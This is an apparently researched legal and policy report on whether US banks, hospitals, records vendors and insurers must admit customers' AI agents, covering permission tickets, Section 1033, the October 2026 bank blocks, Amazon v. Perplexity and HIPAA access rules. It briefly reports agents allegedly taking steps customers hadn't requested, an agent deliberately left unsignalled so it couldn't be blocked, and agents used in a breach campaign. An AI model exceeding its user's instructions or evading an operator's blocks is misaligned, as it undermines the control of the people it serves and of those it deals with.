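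1. The patient proves their identity to a standard known as IAL2, typically with a government ID and a check that it belongs to them.
2. The patient's app sends a request through its network, along with a digital token that vouches for the patient's identity.
3. The request goes to other organisations on the network, which look for a matching patient.
4. Those that find a match and accept the request send back records.

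The patient doesn't need a login for each hospital, or even to remember every place they received care. However, more organisations learn about the patient, because the identity token goes to every organisation that responds (Argonaut Project, *SMART Permission Tickets*, 2026). The patient also loses the chance to deselect data on each hospital's consent screen, so the app's consent screen matters more.

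### How SMART treats an agent

SMART has no category for AI agents. The overview in HL7's *SMART App Launch* (2023) describes one pattern for apps with a user and another for automated programs that connect without one. A patient's agent has features of both, because the patient approves it like any other app, but with `offline_access` it can work for months without the patient present. In practice it connects with `patient/` scopes, as a conventional app that draws charts would.

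As with bank data, the permission doesn't show whether an agent is making the requests or what the user asked it to do. A request for doctors' notes looks the same whether the patient asked about them or the agent decided they might be useful. ONC doesn't treat registration as a review of the app, and its information-blocking rules limit how far hospitals can vet apps.

HL7 is working on a guide to AI transparency. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a web page for an August session with members of the project, describes labels and records of origin for data in FHIR. Such labels could help a doctor tell an AI-written entry from a colleague's, which would matter more if agents could write to records, but they don't limit what an agent can read.

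### A proposal for portable permission

The most relevant proposal of 2026 is the permission ticket, a digitally signed statement of whose data an app may have and within what limits. The Argonaut Project, an industry group that develops FHIR standards, published it as a draft and hopes it will become an HL7 standard. An organisation that the hospital trusts checks the facts and signs the ticket. The app can then present the same ticket to many hospitals without the patient logging in at each one.

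The hospital checks the ticket's signature, its expiry date and whether it has been revoked, and finds the matching patient. It then issues an ordinary access token, limited to access that the app requested, the ticket permits and the hospital's own policy allows.

Tickets would solve part of the blood-sugar problem because they can include a date range, so an agent making a three-year chart could get permission for only three years of data. A hospital that can't enforce one of a ticket's limits must reject the ticket rather than ignore the limit. The Argonaut Project notes that leaving a resource type out of a ticket also keeps the hospital from automatically releasing any records of that type, so a person could review clinical notes first. For longer-lasting tickets, the patient gets a web link for revoking access without the app.

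The draft also covers access delegated to a person, such as a relative or legal guardian. The ticket must state that person's authority to act, such as a power of attorney, and being the patient's daughter isn't enough. The draft has no equivalent for an AI agent. It doesn't distinguish software that a person operates from software that acts by itself, and it leaves each hospital or network to decide whether to admit agents. An agent's ticket would therefore identify the patient and could tie the permission to one company's software, but it wouldn't record that a language model was choosing the requests.

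Another proposal, in *SMART Permission Tickets* (Mandel, 2026), would let a recognized app sign its own tickets, giving the agent's company more responsibility. In Mandel's example, a patient named Dorothy proves her identity and asks an app to collect her records. The app signs a ticket for her observations and prescriptions from 2021 to 2026, and the hospital releases them without requiring another login.

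This would make it much easier for an agent to gather a scattered medical history, but the hospital would have to rely on the app's account of what Dorothy agreed to share. The identity token shows that she proved her identity, but not that she chose those five years or record types. Mandel has also drafted an optional safeguard that lets a hospital hear from the patient directly by sending them through the usual SMART login before it releases anything.

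## Must a bank let a customer's AI agent in?

In late 2026 an American bank can turn away a customer's AI agent without breaking any access rule that federal regulators can enforce. The 2024 Section 1033 rule would have required banks to share account data with companies that customers authorize, including the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, but a court has stopped the government from enforcing it. Even that rule would not have required banks to accept agents that log in with a customer's password or to send money at an agent's request, both of which the largest banks began refusing to do in October.

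### What the banks blocked in October 2026

JPMorgan Chase announced its policy first. On 13 October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents into customer accounts because that was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *"You don't want rogue agents"*, Fortune). A spokesperson then described a narrower policy, under which JPMorgan blocks agents it detects using a customer's banking credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers. That leaves room for a connection through an aggregator such as Plaid.

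Bank of America gave a different reason the next day. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for a payment an AI authorizes. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is talking to agent companies about customers who might be unable to trace money an agent has moved.

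Citi does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, a policy it said protects customers' accounts and information. Customers can still give certain open banking providers limited, read-only access. By 19 October, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

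*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 22 October, reported that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking agents and that Wells Fargo was among the banks trying to contain the risk. Mills's unnamed sources said that banks had found "unauthorized" agents inside customer accounts, though in most of these cases the customer had given the agent the password and only the bank had not agreed. The sources also said that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to take steps that the customer hadn't asked for.

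There is little evidence of agents acting on their own. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", and EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections. Morgan Stanley may have blocked agents as a precaution. Its denial also leaves open whether customers had let ordinary agents in.

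Mills says most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it, much as they have long done for budgeting software such as Quicken. Federal Reserve officials privately welcomed the blocking, 张 reports in *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that draws on the Financial Times. The officials also thought Congress might have to settle how a consumer authorizes autonomous software and who is responsible when it goes wrong. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many large banks, declined to comment.

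### Is an AI agent an "agent" in law?

The strongest legal argument for letting agents in starts with Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, which gives consumers a right to get their account information from their bank in electronic form. The Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". On a quick reading, this definition seems to give an AI agent the same right to the data as the customer.

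In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress used "agent" in its older legal sense of a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, under their control, and owes them loyalty. A lawyer negotiating a sale is one example. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court took much the same view of an AI shopping assistant under a different statute. Software by itself therefore almost certainly isn't an "agent" under Dodd-Frank.

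The company that runs the software could be the customer's legal agent, since a corporation can be an agent. OpenAI, for instance, would have to agree to act on the customer's behalf, follow the customer's instructions and put the customer's interests ahead of its own in that work. A company that offers its assistant on ordinary software terms, with no promise of loyalty, would struggle to show that it meets these conditions.

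"Representative" is a looser word, and most of the dispute is about how broadly to read it. If it covers any company a consumer has authorized, OpenAI and Plaid both qualify, as does a budgeting app with no AI. The banks that challenged the 2024 rule want a narrower reading, in which a representative is close to someone with a trustee's duties. Under that reading, nearly every app and aggregator would lose its legal claim to the data, though banks could still choose to share data with them by contract.

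Banks do have to deal with human agents. A customer can use a power of attorney to appoint someone to manage their money, and in many states a court can order a bank to honour a valid one and pay the other side's legal costs. A customer could in principle appoint a company, but the company would have to accept the role's legal duties, which few software companies would want to do for millions of users.

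### What the 2024 rule would have required

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer bureau, wrote the Section 1033 rule to turn the Act's short right of access into detailed duties. The rule applies to checking and savings accounts, credit cards and digital wallets, but not to mortgages or car loans. It exempts small banks and credit unions, generally those with $850 million or less in assets. A covered bank must share:

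- at least 24 months of transactions, where it has them
- the account balance
- what someone needs to start a payment to or from the account, such as the account and routing numbers or a tokenized substitute
- the account's terms, including fees and interest rates
- upcoming bills
- the customer's name, address, email and phone number

The bank must provide this data through a developer interface, in practice an API. The rule has no category for AI. Any company can become an "authorized third party" by following a set procedure. If the rule were in force, a ChatGPT user's connection through Plaid would go like this:

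1. The consumer sees a disclosure that identifies OpenAI, Plaid and the bank, the kinds of data OpenAI wants and the service it will provide.
2. OpenAI certifies that it will keep to the rule's limits on collecting, using and keeping the data.
3. The consumer signs the disclosure, on paper or electronically.
4. Plaid sends the bank a request with enough information for the bank to confirm who the consumer is, who OpenAI is, that OpenAI followed the procedure and which data it wants.
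5. The bank may ask the consumer to confirm the accounts and the kinds of data. It then has to release them.

These checks address some of banks' concerns about agents. A bank that receives a request through this route knows which company is asking and can check that the customer agreed. But it can't tell whether a person or a language model decided to make the request.

A bank may refuse a company access on risk-management grounds, such as doubts about its data security. The refusal has to relate to a specific risk that the bank knows about, and the bank has to apply the same standard to everyone. It can turn away a company that offers no evidence of adequate security, or one that doesn't publish basic facts about itself, such as its legal name and contact details. A bank could probably refuse a company whose agent had recently leaked customers' data, but probably not every company that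 uses a language model, because that refusal wouldn't depend on anything the particular company had done.

The rule also bars a bank from charging the consumer or the authorized company for the interface or the data, which would rule out the paid access contracts that some banks have since made with aggregators.

The rule pushes companies towards APIs without banning password logins outright. A bank may not let a company use the customer's login details to access its developer interface, and it can't meet its duty to share data just by letting companies log in as the customer and copy what is on the screen. A bank with a working developer interface would owe nothing further to an agent that tried to log in with a password instead.

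Most of what the banks announced in October would therefore have been acceptable under the 2024 rule. The rule covers data, so a bank that refuses to act on an agent's payment instruction doesn't break it. JPMorgan and Citi say that customers can still share data through open banking providers, the route the rule favours. But Citi says this applies only to "certain" providers, which might not have been enough, because the rule requires a bank to have a good reason for each company it leaves out.

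### Where the rule stands

The CFPB finalized the rule in October 2024, and banking groups sued the same day. The largest institutions had until 1 April 2026 to comply. Under new leadership, the bureau then told the court that its own rule was unlawful, and in August 2025 it asked the public how to change it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB reopens its open banking rule for comment* says the request covers data security, privacy, who may receive data on the consumer's behalf, and who should pay for access.

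For AI companies, the most important of these is who may act for the consumer. Mondaq's *CFPB reopens data rights debate with new 1033 rulemaking* also lists the scope of "representative" first. The bureau's questions include whether a representative must owe the consumer fiduciary duties, meaning it is legally bound to put the consumer's interests first.

On 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky suspended the compliance deadlines and barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the bureau finishes reconsidering it. The rule remains in the federal code because the court did not strike it down. The bureau and a fintech trade group both appealed, but the appeals court put both cases on hold in March 2026. The April deadline passed without effect. Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from a company that sells data-sharing services to banks, says bank examiners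 currently can't cite a bank for breaking the rule.

The bureau first planned to make its changes quickly through an interim rule. After it won $145 million in extra funding, it returned to the slower process of publishing a proposal and taking public comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). On 6 August 2026 it sent a proposal to the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) noted that nobody outside the government had yet seen it. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on fees.

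The proposal was still under review in October. The usual 90-day review period ended in early November, although reviews can last longer. Once the bureau publishes the proposal, the public will typically have about 60 days to comment. The bureau must then write a final version, so a new rule is unlikely before well into 2027. The rule may well be challenged in court. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported that experts expected either the banks or the fintechs to sue, depending on the fee terms.

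New York may act first, through two matching bills introduced in March 2026 that would ban access fees, extend the right to small businesses and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The bills would cover any institution serving New York residents, so an Ohio bank would have to comply for its customers in Brooklyn. Both were still in committee in October, according to Bloom Credit.

For now, read-only access in the United States depends largely on agreements between banks and aggregators. A customer who has connected ChatGPT to a checking account relies on the bank's willingness to keep the connection open.

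### Can a bank stop an agent that has the customer's password?

A bank can first enforce its contract with the customer. Mills reports that most banks require customers to log in themselves, and banks are rewriting their terms to deal with agents. Giving an agent a password usually breaks those terms, even if the customer wants the agent to have it. The bank can end the session or restrict the account, and some banks also use their terms to try to make the customer liable for whatever the agent does.

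The AI company never signed that contract, so a bank that wants to sue it needs another legal basis. The obvious choice is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law. It lets a business sue someone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, obtains information from it and causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A bank's servers easily count as protected computers.

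The leading case on AI agents involves Amazon's online store. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, released a web browser called Comet with an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, the browser loads the Amazon page on the user's own computer. The Assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to have the browser signal when the Assistant was active. Such a signal would have made the Assistant easy to block.

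Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in San Francisco, temporarily banned the Assistant. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she found that the user's permission was not enough without Amazon's. That reasoning would have let a bank sue the company behind almost any agent that used a customer's password after the bank had told the company to stop.

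The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that Amazon probably couldn't show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is a company, but its servers never communicated with Amazon's. All communication went through the user's own browser, so the user accessed the store, with the Assistant's help.

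Perplexity likened Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide where to go next, and pointed to a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. Smith found that neither side's precedents fit well. In the Facebook case, the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and considered only whether it had permission.

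The court also thought that a ban would hurt the public. Smith wrote that it "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place. The case continues in the district court.

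The ruling doesn't settle whether a user's permission is enough when a website's operator has refused access. The appeals court concluded that the company probably hadn't accessed the site, so it didn't need to decide whose permission counted. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) accordingly describes the ruling as potentially "a measure of protection" for AI developers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled only on the facts before it.

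Those facts may not match many banking agents. Comet runs on the user's computer, but some agents work in a browser on their company's servers. When such an agent opens a bank's website, the company's server contacts the bank's, and the bank could argue that this is the access missing in Perplexity's case. Other appeals courts also don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, so a bank in New York could bring the same claim there and might get a different ruling.

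The ruling doesn't oblige anyone to let an agent in. Amazon lost an order that would have kept Perplexity away, but it can still try to detect and block agents. In September, Wallstreetcn reported that Amazon had blocked the shopping agent in Muse, Meta's new personal assistant. Banks can likewise refuse an agent's login, even though they may find it hard to sue some agent companies for using a customer's password.

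### Are the banks right to refuse?

The banks' best argument is that they can't tell whose software is logging in. One bank executive told Axios that the bank struggles to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer has authorized a particular one. A criminal with a stolen password can run the same kind of software as a customer's assistant, from the same kind of server, and reach the same payment form. Banks have also spent years telling customers never to share a password. A Chase spokesperson repeated that advice to Axios, and it would be much harder to give if the bank had to make an exception for AI agents.

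Banks also point to the cost of mistakes. An agent may pay the wrong person or misunderstand an instruction, and it isn't clear who should bear the loss. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the growing use of agents in transactions to test existing consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. Bank of America reasonably wants to settle who bears the loss before it lets agents move money, since it might have to refund a customer for a mistake made by an agent it never agreed to admit.

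Reports of attacks by AI agents add to the worry. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly helped to breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records from two of them. The campaign is a good reason to be suspicious of unidentified automated traffic, but its agents weren't helping customers with their banking, so it shows very little about how often a customer's own assistant goes wrong.

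Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Large banks pay almost nothing on many checking accounts, and most customers don't bother to move the money. An agent could move it for them every week. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that assistants could shift households' spare cash from accounts paying an average of 0.1% to ones paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, according to 张. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined annual profit.

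That figure is a ceiling, because many customers would not move their money and much of the money is needed for bills due within days. But it is large enough that the banks' judgement of the risks is hard to take on trust. According to Albu, lenders have raised the possible loss of deposits with regulators. Slok goes further and argues that the loss would threaten the financial system, because banks use these cheap deposits to make loans. Regulators may want to consider that, but it is an argument for protecting banks from competition, which is a different aim from protecting customers from theft.

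Fintech companies have long argued that banks use their control over data to hold back competitors, and a fintech trade group went to court to defend the 2024 rule. The dispute over agents raises the same issue. If a bank can block every outside agent and offer its own, customers may end up with an assistant that is unlikely to suggest a better account elsewhere. Dimon said JPMorgan was building its own tools to protect customers, but he didn't describe them.

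Civil-liberties groups worry about who decides what software people use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit vacates injunction against Perplexity's AI agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer-access laws. If a website owner's objection were enough to make a user's tool illegal, large companies could use those laws to control how people visit their sites. The argument is weaker when a bank only refuses a login and doesn't sue, but it is a good reason not to give banks new grounds to sue.

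Whether customers have another way to connect an agent matters more than either side's motives. A customer who wants an agent to read their account can usually connect it through an aggregator with a read-only token. This is safer than sharing a password and nearly as useful, so banks seem justified in refusing password logins for reading. The refusal is harder to justify when a bank doesn't support an aggregator or leaves out data that the customer can see on its website.

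A customer who wants an agent to make payments has no such alternative at most banks. The agent can recommend a transfer, but the customer has to carry it out. For an occasional move into savings, that is a small inconvenience, and it provides the human approval Moynihan wants. It is a much bigger problem for someone who needs help with banking because of a disability, or who wants an agent to pay 20 bills a month.

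Blocking logins also doesn't stop every payment. With the customer's agreement, an agent could open a savings account at another bank and have that bank collect the money over the ACH network. The October policies wouldn't prevent this, so they protect customers and the banks' deposits less than the announcements suggest.

A bank can also let an agent in but limit what it can do. In August the German broker and bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Hong reports. The assistants can analyse a customer's portfolio, set up savings plans and prepare trades, but the customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. An American bank could similarly let an agent prepare a bill payment for the customer to approve in the bank's own app. This would give customers a reason to stop sharing passwords and leave the bank with a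 clear record of who agreed to what.

Banks in the EU and the UK have much less choice. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, and the matching UK regulations require banks to admit licensed companies to customers' payment accounts when the customer consents. Unlike the American rule, this duty covers starting payments as well as reading account data. A bank can't insist on a contract first, and it may refuse access only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorized or fraudulent access, which it must report to the regulator. The UK's competition authority also ordered the nine largest providers of personal and small-business accounts to build common APIs. The right of access belongs to the licensed company, not its software, so OpenAI would need its own licence or have to connect through a licensed firm such as TrueLayer. The customer normally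 still approves each payment with their own bank, except for exempt ones such as some small or recurring payments. An agent that simply logs in with the customer's password has no right to be admitted there either.

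## Must a hospital, records vendor or health insurer let a patient's AI agent in?

A hospital, records vendor or health insurer must usually let a patient's AI agent in if the agent connects through the interface already offered to patients' apps. American health law treats a request from an app the patient chose much like a request from the patient, and anyone who refuses it needs a specific reason. The duty covers only copies of records, so a hospital doesn't have to let an agent book appointments, message a doctor or change the chart.

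### Which rules apply to whom

Three sets of federal rules overlap. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) gives patients a right to copies of their records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking unless an exception in the regulations applies, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the big public insurance programmes, requires many insurers to offer an API for members' apps.

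| | HIPAA right of access | Information-blocking rules | CMS insurer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Most hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and health insurers | Healthcare providers, developers of certified records software, health information networks | Private Medicare plans, Medicaid and children's insurance programmes, plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace |
| What they must do | Give patients copies of their records, in the format they ask for where practical | Avoid practices likely to interfere with access to electronic records | Run an API through which members' apps can collect claims and other data |
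| When they may refuse an app | It endangers the security of their own systems | The refusal fits an exception, or another law requires it | It poses an unacceptable security risk, judged by criteria that apply to every app |
| Who enforces | The health department's Office for Civil Rights | The department's inspector general, with ONC and CMS | CMS |

A records vendor such as Epic handles data on a hospital's behalf, so the patient's HIPAA request goes to the hospital. But the information-blocking rules apply to the vendor directly. HIPAA also covers insurers, but the information-blocking rules usually don't, unless the insurer also runs a health information network or sells certified software. Most employer health plans fall outside the CMS rules as well, so their members have only the HIPAA right.

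### What the patient's own right covers

Under HIPAA, a patient can ask for an electronic copy of their records in a particular form, and the hospital must provide it in that form if it readily can. A hospital with certified software already has a patient API that apps can use, so it would struggle to argue that it can't readily send the same data to one more app.

The health department has just strengthened this right. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that hospitals and insurers will have 15 calendar days to answer a request instead of 30, with one possible extension of 30 days. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter from the congressional watchdog GAO, gives the effective date as 19 January 2027. Hospitals and insurers must comply 180 days later, in mid-July. An API returns records in seconds, so the shorter deadline will matter most for records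 that the API leaves out, such as old scanned charts.

The more important change for agents is that the rule explicitly recognizes the "personal health application", a consumer's app that no hospital or insurer manages. In 2020 a federal court narrowed patients' power to have records sent to third parties and found that the cap on copying fees didn't apply to those requests, so it mattered whether an app counted as the patient or as a third party. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, a person's own right of access includes receiving records through such an app. Pennic reports that the transfer must be free.

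The rule separates apps that mainly serve the patient from products that work for a healthcare organisation. Health in ChatGPT, which a patient connects to their own record, looks like a personal health application and can rely on the patient's right. OpenAI's Epic plugin for clinicians does not look like one and cannot rely on that right, because it works for the hospital.

A hospital may still have one argument for refusing access. The department's 2021 proposal excluded apps that manage the data mainly for their developer's benefit. If the department reads the final definition the same way, a hospital could argue that an AI company's app falls outside it because the company trains its models on patients' records.

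### What a hospital can do about an app it distrusts

The Office for Civil Rights said in 2019 guidance on health apps that a hospital can't refuse to connect to an app because it worries the app will leak a patient's records or sell them to advertisers. The hospital may refuse only when it needs to protect its own systems. HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026* reports that the Office will treat a refusal as a violation unless the hospital can show that connecting to the particular app would endanger those systems.

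According to the same guidance, a hospital isn't liable under HIPAA for what an app later does with a patient's data if the patient chose the app and the hospital had no part in providing it. HIPAA usually stops protecting the data once the app has it, so the hospital has good reason to warn the patient.

ONC, the part of the department that writes the information-blocking rules, set conditions for these warnings in 2020. A warning must deal with current privacy or security risks, be accurate and unbiased, and treat apps alike. A hospital could tell every patient, "This app isn't part of the hospital, and health privacy law may not protect your records once it has them." It could also ask app companies to confirm basic privacy practices and tell patients which companies have not. If the patient still wants to go ahead, the hospital must release the records.

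A warning shown only for AI apps would be harder to defend. A hospital could fairly point out that chatbots sometimes misread test results, but ONC's conditions cover privacy and security, not the quality of an app's answers. Making patients click through the warning several times, or call the hospital to confirm, would start to look like interference.

### What a records vendor can check, and what it can charge

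Before an agent's company can connect to hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health, it has to register its app with the vendor. ONC's conditions for certified software, which date from 2020, limit what happens next:

1. The company asks to register its app.
2. The vendor may check that the company is who it claims to be. The check must be objective, the same for everyone and complete within ten business days.
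3. The vendor must then enable the app for live use within five business days.

The process should therefore take no more than three weeks. It doesn't let the vendor test the app's medical advice, inspect its code or decide whether patients need another assistant. A vendor can verify that a registration request comes from OpenAI, but it can't reject the request on the grounds that OpenAI's product uses a language model.

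The vendor also can't charge the app's company for ordinary access to patients' records, whereas banks want to charge for similar access to their customers' data. The vendor may charge the hospital for building and running the API, including the extra cost of heavy use. It may charge the app's company only for optional services that the app doesn't need in order to work.

It also means the hospital could end up paying for an AI company's inefficient software. If a patient's agent fetches the entire record each time the patient asks a question, the vendor can pass the cost to the hospital, but neither can charge the agent's company. The 2020 rules were written for apps that updated once a day or when the user opened them, and this arrangement will become more of a problem as more patients use agents.

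ONC's October 2026 rule includes a section on these API conditions, and most of the rule takes effect in late December. A company registering an agent in 2027 should check the deadlines and fees against the new text.

### What insurers must provide

CMS's 2020 rule requires the insurers it covers to make a claim available to members' apps within one business day of processing it. From January 2027, these insurers must also give those apps information about prior authorization (the insurer's advance approval for a treatment), except for drugs. An agent could then tell a patient that the insurer has approved a scan, or why it refused one.

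An insurer may deny or cut off an app's access if the insurer's own security risk analysis finds that the connection would put members' data on its systems at unacceptable risk. It must use objective, verifiable criteria and apply them fairly to all apps. Automated monitoring is allowed, so an insurer could block an agent that it detects trying to open other members' files. It could not block an agent simply because it dislikes AI assistants. The insurer must also give members plain advice about choosing an app and protecting their data.

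CMS is more cautious with its own data. Traditional Medicare shares claims through an API called Blue Button 2.0, and CMS reviews an app before giving it live access.

### When the information-blocking rules allow a limit

The exceptions work as safe harbours. A hospital that meets every condition of an exception is protected. One that falls short hasn't necessarily broken the law, but the government will judge what it did on the facts. Five exceptions could plausibly justify limits on agents:

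| Exception | What it can justify | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Withholding data that would put someone in danger | A clinician who has treated the patient judges that release could endanger life or physical safety, or the data is corrupt, mistaken or belongs to someone else. The limit goes no further than necessary. |
| Privacy | Withholding data when a legal requirement, such as written consent, hasn't been met, or when the patient asks for it | The hospital follows the relevant privacy law and applies its policy consistently. |
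| Security | Blocking or restricting a risky connection | The measure addresses a specific risk, treats similar cases alike and follows a written security policy or a finding that no less restrictive measure would work. |
| Infeasibility | Declining a request that the hospital cannot reasonably meet | The obstacle is of a recognized kind, such as a disaster or data that can't be separated. The hospital explains its reasons in writing within ten business days. |
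| Health IT performance | Taking systems down for maintenance, or acting against an app that slows them | The action lasts no longer than necessary, treats apps consistently and respects existing service agreements. |

Under the harm exception, distress alone doesn't justify withholding patients' own records from them, even if a doctor expects an agent to frighten a patient by misreading a biopsy report. A clinician also has to make the judgement for the particular patient, so a hospital can't use the exception to adopt a general policy against AI explanations of test results.

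The law also holds vendors to a stricter standard than doctors and hospitals. A vendor breaks the rules if it knew or should have known that its practice was likely to interfere with access, but a doctor or hospital breaks them only if it knew that the practice was unreasonable. A hospital that blocked an agent in an honest but clumsy attempt at security would therefore have a defence that a vendor such as Epic would lack.

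### Testing the rules: an agent that asks every minute

Suppose a patient tells an agent to watch for a blood test result. The agent checks the hospital's API every minute, or 1,440 times a day. If 10,000 patients did the same, the hospital's server would receive about 167 requests a second, nearly all for results that hadn't arrived.

The hospital can slow these agents down. Under the performance exception, it may act against an app that is harming the system, for as long as the harm lasts. A permanent cap is harder to justify under this exception, which covers temporary action. But a cap that still lets the agent check every 15 minutes would barely delay the patient, so the hospital could argue that such a cap doesn't interfere with access. That argument is strongest if the hospital publishes the cap in advance, applies it to every app and sets it according to what the server can handle.

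A hospital would take a much greater risk if it limited AI agents to one request a day while letting conventional apps check every hour. It would need evidence that agents cause a problem that other apps making the same number of requests do not.

### Testing the rules: a ban on every AI client

A hospital that refused all AI clients would struggle to qualify for any exception in the table. The patient has agreed to share the data, so privacy isn't an obstacle. The hospital already sends the same records to other apps, so it can't claim that sending them is infeasible. Some AI clients will make only a few requests a week, so protecting the system's performance wouldn't justify banning them all. The security exception is the most promising, but it requires a measure aimed at a specific risk.

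A hospital might cite prompt injection as a specific risk, but an attack on a patient's read-only agent mostly endangers that patient's own copy of the data. HIPAA allows a refusal only to protect the hospital's systems, which are no worse off after such an attack. The hospital would have a far better case for blocking one company whose keys had been stolen, until the company replaced them.

In *Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare* (2025), the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states upheld an order stopping a records vendor from blocking automated software. Real Time analyses nursing-home records and, with the homes' permission, used software to collect them from PointClickCare's records system. PointClickCare, citing security and system performance, then put up CAPTCHA puzzles that the software couldn't solve. The court found that PointClickCare was probably engaged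 in information blocking and probably couldn't rely on the exceptions it had raised.

Although the ruling came early in the case and the software served nursing homes rather than patients, the ruling suggests that a vendor can't defeat a claim just by calling automated access dangerous. Real Time had to sue under Maryland's unfair competition law because the Cures Act doesn't let private companies or patients sue over information blocking.

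An agent that logs in to a patient portal with the patient's password has a weaker claim. Another exception, on the manner of access, generally lets a hospital that can't agree to the requested method offer a standard alternative, such as its patient API. A hospital could therefore end the agent's portal session and direct the patient to the API, much as JPMorgan directs customers to open banking providers. But if the patient wants something that appears only in the portal, the hospital still has to find a way to provide it.

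### Did the government write AI agents into the rules?

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule known as HTI-5 that would revise the definitions of "access" and "use" of health records to cover automated means, but the change isn't final. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the proposed wording as "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems". The National Law Review reports that ONC's examples included agentic AI and robotic process automation, which is software that clicks through screens as a person would.

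ONC also wanted to make it harder to refuse requests. Its proposal would have removed a rule that lets data holders call a request infeasible because an outside company wants to modify records. It would have narrowed or deleted another ground for infeasibility, used by hospitals that had already offered alternative ways to share the data. It would also have removed the exception for organisations that share data only through TEFCA, the national exchange network. ONC believed that some companies were using these exceptions to keep out competitors.

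The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, left all of this out. It amends the regulations on software certification and TEFCA, but not those on information blocking. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC significantly scaled back its plans. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, thanked ONC for taking its objections seriously and deferring the information-blocking changes "to allow time for additional consideration".

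The existing rules may cover AI agents anyway. They define access broadly and make no exception for automated requests, and ONC described its new wording as a way "to emphasize" that automated means count. *HTI-5*, by the health data commentator healthapiguy, likewise reads the revised definitions as a clarification. The opposing argument is that ONC could have settled the question and chose not to. That argument is weak for an agent using the ordinary patient API, because the hospital's duty there doesn't depend on whether a person or a model makes the requests. It is stronger for software that clicks through a portal.

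### How much enforcement has there been?

In 2019, the Office for Civil Rights began a campaign on complaints about the HIPAA right of access. It had completed 53 enforcement actions by March 2025, when it fined Oregon Health & Science University $200,000. These cases typically involved slow or incomplete copies of records. They show that the Office will pursue an individual patient's complaint, but they do not show how it would treat a hospital that blocked an AI app.

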